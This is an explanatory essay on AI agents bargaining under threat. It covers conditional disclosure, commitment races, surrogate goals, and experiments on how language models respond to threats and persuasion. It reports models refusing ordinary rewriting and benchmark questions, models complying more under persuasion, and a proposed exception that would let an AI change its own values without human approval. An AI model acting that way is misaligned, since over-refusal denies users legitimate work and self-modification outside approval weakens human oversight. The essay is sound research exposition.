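An agent might also disclose only to opponents that have promised not to misuse what they learn. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. The figures here are invented. The countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The second country would win 60% of the time if its army is strong and 20% if it is weak, and only that country knows how strong its army is.

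The first country thinks its opponent's army is probably weak and offers 10, which is just enough to satisfy a weak opponent. A strong opponent expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it refuses the offer and they go to war. If it let inspectors in, the offer would rise to 50, but the inspectors would also discover a gap in its defences, and it would lose 15 to a sneak attack there. It therefore turns the inspectors away. Weak opponents do the same, so refusing inspection is not evidence of weakness.

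In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain that unravelling would return without the gap. A strong country would prove its strength, and a weak one would give itself away by refusing. If a country could prove its strength without revealing the gap, it wouldn't need conditions to avoid the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face the same difficulty if proving one fact means sharing source code or all the parameters of a network whose parts can't be separated.

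With conditional disclosure, the second country admits inspectors only if the first has committed to give a strong opponent 60 and not to exploit the gap. A strong country gets 60 instead of 50, and the first country keeps 40 instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting. A weak country can't claim the 60 because it would fail the inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium, in which agents' rules can read each other, to agents with private information. If the other side has adopted the expected rule, an agent's rule discloses the agent's private facts and carries out the agreed actions. Otherwise, it punishes the other side and reveals nothing to it. They prove that such rules can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it.

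Such rules could do better than silence in the game with strong and weak defenders. In return for proof, the attacker could make a binding promise to leave strong defenders alone and make only a minor attack on weak ones. The defender would average 2.5 and the attacker 2, compared with 2 and 1.5 without the AI. The attacker would have to keep its promise even after learning that a defender was weak, when a major attack would earn it 1 more. A strong defender would also have to withhold its proof from any attacker that made no promise.

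The theorem therefore assumes that agents can verify each other's private facts and make binding commitments that the other side can read. If the agreed actions involve chance, the agents also need a random signal that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions had these abilities in 2023, and present the theorem as an ideal to work towards.

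They also describe a version based on Oesterheld's programs, which simulate each other. If each program discloses unconditionally 1% of the time, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating.

An agent that shares its program may reveal private facts before any condition on disclosing them applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can report only what the rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

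*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for an inventor who has to reveal an idea to sell it. Each side's AI agent negotiates inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. If the agents don't reach a deal, the hardware deletes everything. Hackers sometimes break into such hardware, so the proposal splits the secret among several providers. Even then, the arrangement fully protects only ideas worth less than a threshold, which depends on how likely colluding providers are to be caught and what they would lose.

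Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that the classic unravelling results assume nobody can take back a disclosure, and that reliable deletion may change what agents choose to reveal. Deletion wouldn't necessarily protect a weak country, though. If a strong country could use it to prove its strength without revealing the gap in its defences, it would no longer have an innocent reason to refuse inspection, and a refusal would again suggest weakness.

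The agents would also have to recognise a secure box. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They varied only what the models were told about secure hardware, and used no such hardware in the tests.

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
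|---|---|
| No secure hardware | 0.30 |
| Secure hardware, with no check available | 0.45 |
| Secure hardware, and a check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| Secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models. Disclosure rose in seven models after a successful check but fell in the other three, including GPT-4o, where it dropped by about 71%. Models that react like those three would miss deals that the hardware made safe. Claiming to use secure hardware without offering any way to check raised average disclosure by nearly half, so an opponent could use an unsupported claim to get more information from some agents.

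## Threats against an agent known to give in

A threat succeeds if the target would rather give in than risk refusing, so whoever makes the threat needs to know what the target expects to happen if it refuses. They usually hope to do no damage, whereas an attacker who looks for weak defenders wants to know how much damage it can do.

Suppose an AI agent manages money for its owner, and someone threatens to do $100 of damage to the owner unless the agent pays. The agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that the threatener will follow through. It therefore expects refusing to cost 0.6 × $100 = $60, and it will pay any demand below that. A threatener who can read the agent's probability can work out this limit and demand $59.

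Suppose the threatener can't read the agent's credence and thinks it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. If the agent refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat, at a cost to itself of 10. A demand for 29 always succeeds. A demand for 59 succeeds half the time, for an average gain of (59 − 10)/2 = 24.5, so the threatener asks for 29. If it could read the credence, it would ask for 29 when the credence was 0.3 and 59 when it was 0.6, for an average gain of 44. An agent with a credence of 0.6 would then lose 30 more, much as a buyer pays more when the seller knows its price limit.

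As in the ticket example, the opponent can also try to raise the credence before exploiting it. Here, each 0.1 increase is worth another 10 to the opponent.

The agent has some reason to doubt the threat. Once the agent has refused, punishing it lowers the threatener's payoff by 10 and gains nothing, so a threatener who cared only about this one encounter would not follow through. The agent therefore needs some other reason to hold a credence as high as 0.6 that it will be punished, such as the threatener's reputation for revenge or a program that punishes refusals automatically.

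### A policy of never paying

Suppose the agent's policy is to refuse every threat, whatever the consequences, and the threatener can read that policy. The threatener now gains nothing by making a threat and loses 10 by carrying it out, so a threatener who understands this has no reason to make one. The agent could even publish its credence of 0.6, because no one could use it to set a demand any longer.

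A policy of refusing threats protects the owner only if threateners can read it. A threatener who doesn't know about it will make the threat anyway, and the owner may suffer the damage. The agent also has to be bound to the policy, because once a threatener demands 20, paying looks better than an expected loss of 60. Refusal therefore has to be a visible commitment, as in the published programs that cooperate only under set conditions.

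Refusing most of the time isn't enough. If the agent pays a demand for 59 with probability q, and the threatener punishes every refusal, the threat earns on average

$$59q - 10(1-q),$$

which is positive when q is above 10/69, or about 14.5%. An agent that gives in one time in five is still worth threatening. If punishing cost the threatener only 1, an agent that gave in one time in fifty would be too.

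An agent with this policy must also recognise threats. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. Suppose a bestselling author tells her publisher she will leave unless it spends another $300,000 on promotion. If the publisher's agent treats this as a threat, the publisher may lose her over a reasonable request. If the agent treats all such demands as ordinary bargaining, extortionists can phrase their threats the same way. Publishing the agent's test for threats would make this easier, since a threatener could reword a demand until it passed.

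Baumann also warns that a refusal policy may provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. Because the policy reduces what threateners can gain, they have a reason to punish agents that adopt it, to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at whatever the owner cares about most. Baumann doesn't think this objection is decisive, and thinks firm refusal might still be valuable.

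### When both sides commit

A known refusal policy deters only threateners that can still change their plans. If the threatener has already committed to punishing every refusal, an agent without a policy is certain to lose 100 by refusing, so it does better to pay 99. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyses the advantage of committing first.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies the idea to advanced AI. The problem arises among agents that choose only by the consequences of their options. If someone maliciously leaves such an agent with only bad options, it ignores how they came about and picks the least bad one, which rewards whoever committed first. Each side therefore wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before thinking about what the other side will do, and the result can be disastrous.

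The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which each of two AIs can bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each AI can check the other's commitment only after a delay, so both might lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%. In the threat example, the same delay could leave the agent bound to refuse and the threatener bound to punish the refusal. The owner would lose 100 and the threatener 10, although either commitment might have worked if the other side had read it in time.

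An AI could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this may not help, because if the other side can read the exception, it knows that a high enough demand will make the AI back down. The AI may foresee this and leave the exception out.

A compulsory waiting period is another possible remedy. Commitments would not bind anyone until the period ended, when each side could confirm or withdraw its own in light of what others had decided. But this could set off new races over the final decision.

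*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side, since it can't give in to threats it hasn't yet predicted. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left the more limited claim that the proposal might prevent a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

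Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks from interacting AI systems. They suggest exploring remedies such as limiting AI systems' power to commit themselves and keeping people involved in the systems' decisions.

### Giving threats a harmless target

An owner who can't prevent threats may be able to make them less destructive by giving the agent an additional goal that the owner doesn't care about, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's post the following year introduced the name "surrogate goal".

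Baumann imagines a woman who makes herself care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

In a simpler example, the threatener threatens to burn its own money. Suppose the agent thinks that burning 10 would be exactly as bad as an attack that costs the threatener 10 and does 100 worth of damage to the agent's owner. The table compares the two threats.

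| Threat and outcome | Effect on the owner | Effect on the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Attack threatened, agent pays | −59 | +59 |
| Attack threatened, agent refuses, threatener attacks | −100 | −10 |
| Burning threatened, agent pays | −59 | +59 |
| Burning threatened, agent refuses, threatener burns the money | 0 | −10 |

The threatener loses nothing by threatening to burn money. The owner no longer suffers when a threat fails, but still loses 59 whenever one succeeds. Baumann presents surrogate goals as protection against the worst outcomes, not as a way to end extortion.

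In this example, the threatener has no reason to prefer burning money to attacking. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. The agent could treat the threatener burning 9 as equal to an attack that costs the threatener 10, so the threatener would save 1 each time it carried out a threat. A much larger discount would encourage more extortion.

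The right discount is hard to find. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann (2018) explains that a threatener may have private information about its costs. If an attack would cost it only 5, unknown to the owner, it will threaten to attack rather than to burn 9. The owner can allow for this by offering a larger discount, but that makes the agent a more attractive target for other threateners.

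A threatener might also threaten the surrogate goal and the agent's real goals together to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead. The agent also shouldn't waste its owner's resources on the surrogate goal when nobody is making threats. One solution is to choose something that almost never happens. Another is to have the agent care about it only when it results from a threat, but then the agent must be able to recognise threats, as it must under a refusal policy.

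### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed a more general form of the idea. In their example, two countries want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If only one country demands the desert, that country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war.

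The countries can publicly instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice with the same payoffs, so they should make the same demands, but no war follows when both demand the desert.

Suppose war gives each country a payoff of −5 and a clash between leaders gives each 1. In one equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in six, so war breaks out in 1 case in 36 and each country gets 5/6 on average. Under the new instructions, the representatives demand the desert just as often, but each country gets 1 on average.

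Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that both sides are certain to do at least as well as they would have otherwise. The countries have to assume that representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way, but they don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on a fair division. Like Tennenholtz's program, each instruction takes effect only if the other side's visible instruction matches it, because otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed leader.

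Some games have several such improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a side can accept whichever one the other prefers, since removing the conflict usually helps both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that can renegotiate when their original demands conflict. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, renegotiation leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded.

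### The threatener has to believe in the new goal

Threateners choose a target according to what they think the agent values. An owner might therefore announce a surrogate goal without giving it to the agent. If threateners believed the announcement, they would threaten to burn money, and the agent could refuse without harming anyone but them. But since the owner would benefit from lying, threateners have good reason to doubt the announcement. If they doubt a real surrogate goal, they will threaten the owner as before. Baumann notes that this outcome is no worse than having no surrogate goal.

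An agent's behavior may not show whether it has a surrogate goal. In his follow-up, Baumann observes that an agent that keeps avoiding death gives strong evidence that it values survival. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal ignores platinum spheres until someone threatens to make one, so observers see no sign that it cares about them. It could prove that it cares by spending money to prevent spheres, at its owner's expense. Baumann's preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

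In this case, the owner benefits when a potential enemy reads the agent accurately. But the same inspection could do harm if it also revealed the agent's credence, just as letting in inspectors would have revealed the gap in a country's defences.

The threatener also needs to know that the agent will give in as readily as before. An owner who loses nothing when someone burns money will be tempted to make the agent refuse more often. Threateners who expect this will go back to threatening attacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may therefore work only if the owner adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The agent that sets the bargaining policy would then already care about the surrogate goal and would not want to be reckless with it.

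A rule meant to keep an AI under control could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and the AI later faces threats when it cannot reach any humans. The group suggests an exception for that situation, but an exception that lets an AI change its own values would need careful checking.

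Some commitments can be checked without inspecting the agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, including promises not to take certain actions. For example, a country can see whether its neighbour has kept a promise not to send an army. A surrogate goal is harder to check this way, because the agent gives evidence of it only when someone makes a threat.

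### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In April 2026, researchers published what they believed were the first experiments with surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 threat scenarios, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to buy a listing in a business directory, and the company behind it threatens to spread damaging rumours unless he changes his mind. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money. The scenarios also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

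The language model had to advise the target whether to give in. The researchers took 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often the model would recommend paying. If an unmodified model recommended paying in 5 of 20 answers when the threat was to spread rumours, a model with the surrogate goal should recommend paying equally often when the threat is to burn money.

The researchers scored each method by the average squared difference between these two probabilities. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, two identical models that each gave in half the time would typically seem about 16 percentage points apart by chance. The researchers subtracted the expected effect of chance, so some estimates came out slightly below zero.

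They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to treat a threat to burn money as seriously as an ordinary threat. In the second, the model first checked whether someone was threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with an ordinary threat and then answered that version without any mention of surrogate goals. The third was the same, but used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. The fourth fine-tuned a model to give the desired answers directly, using 69 of the scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

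The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The table compares the methods on two measures. The last column shows how much each method changed the models' decisions in a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, in which money might burn but nobody made a threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
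| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Direct fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The order in the middle column was the same across models. GPT-3.5's result for the three-step method is unreliable because the model refused to rewrite many scenarios, leaving only 55 of the 101 usable. Fine-tuning the model on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was stronger.

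A surrogate goal should not change responses to ordinary threats. Direct fine-tuning and the three-step method caused no detectable change, while the simple prompt changed these responses considerably. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also did well at not making models give in to pointless threats, but the simple prompt's effect on this varied between models.

The researchers also tested whether the methods damaged the models' general abilities. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, mostly because the model refused more questions. It did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. The other methods had little or no effect on the test scores. The researchers favour the three-step method, which came close to the best match and had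 the fewest side effects.

The fine-tuned model was a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, trained in April 2024, two years before the results were published. Today's models follow complicated instructions much better, so a simple prompt might now be enough without fine-tuning. The side effects could also be different.

The experiment tested only how the target responds to threats. No threatener inspected the agent or chose which threat to make, so the results don't show whether surrogate goals would divert threats. The three-step method could also be hard to verify. It leaves the network that gives the advice unchanged and puts the surrogate goal only in a program that rewrites threats before they reach the network. A threatener who inspected the network alone would find no sign of the goal. The threatener would also have to read the program and confirm that the agent always used it. Direct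 fine-tuning puts the goal into the network's weights, where it is harder to read than in a program.

### Do language models respond to threats at all?

Before they could test surrogate goals, the researchers had to get the models to respond to threats sensibly. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suggest that people in the models' training text rarely make threats, even silly-looking ones, unless the target has some reason to care, so a model might reasonably learn to take all threats seriously.

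The researchers solved the problem with long instructions that included examples of threats to resist and threats to accept. The models' later behaviour therefore partly reflects those instructions and is weak evidence of how often an agent without them would hand over its owner's money.

Many users believe that threats improve a model's work. Programmers have added threats and offers of tips to prompts since at least 2023, and Search Engine Journal quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested both tactics on difficult academic benchmarks in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). Neither had a meaningful effect on overall performance. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would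 help.

This is good evidence against threatening a chatbot to get better answers, but it shows very little about coercion. A model answering an exam question has nothing to hand over, and a threat can't give it knowledge it lacks. An agent being coerced has to choose between paying and risking harm to its owner. A model could score the same on every benchmark with or without threats and still pay 59 whenever someone threatened its owner.

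The average also doesn't show whether a wording has a large effect in a particular case, which would matter most to an attacker. A prompt meant to improve exam results has to help with most questions, but an extortionist needs only one message that works on one agent, and may be able to keep trying until one does. The large changes on individual questions show that wording can matter a great deal even when it makes no difference overall.

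Benchmark scores can also miss a model's willingness to do what it should refuse. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that classic persuasion techniques made three newer models more compliant with such requests.

A better test of coercion would give an agent a budget and an owner to protect, then vary the demand, the threatened damage and the evidence that the threatener will follow through. If the most the agent will pay rises with the damage and with its credence that the threat will be carried out, a threatener can profit from reading that credence. If the agent pays or refuses for unrelated reasons, such as the tone of the message, its credence is of little use to a threatener. The agent might still be easy to exploit, but trying different messages would work better.
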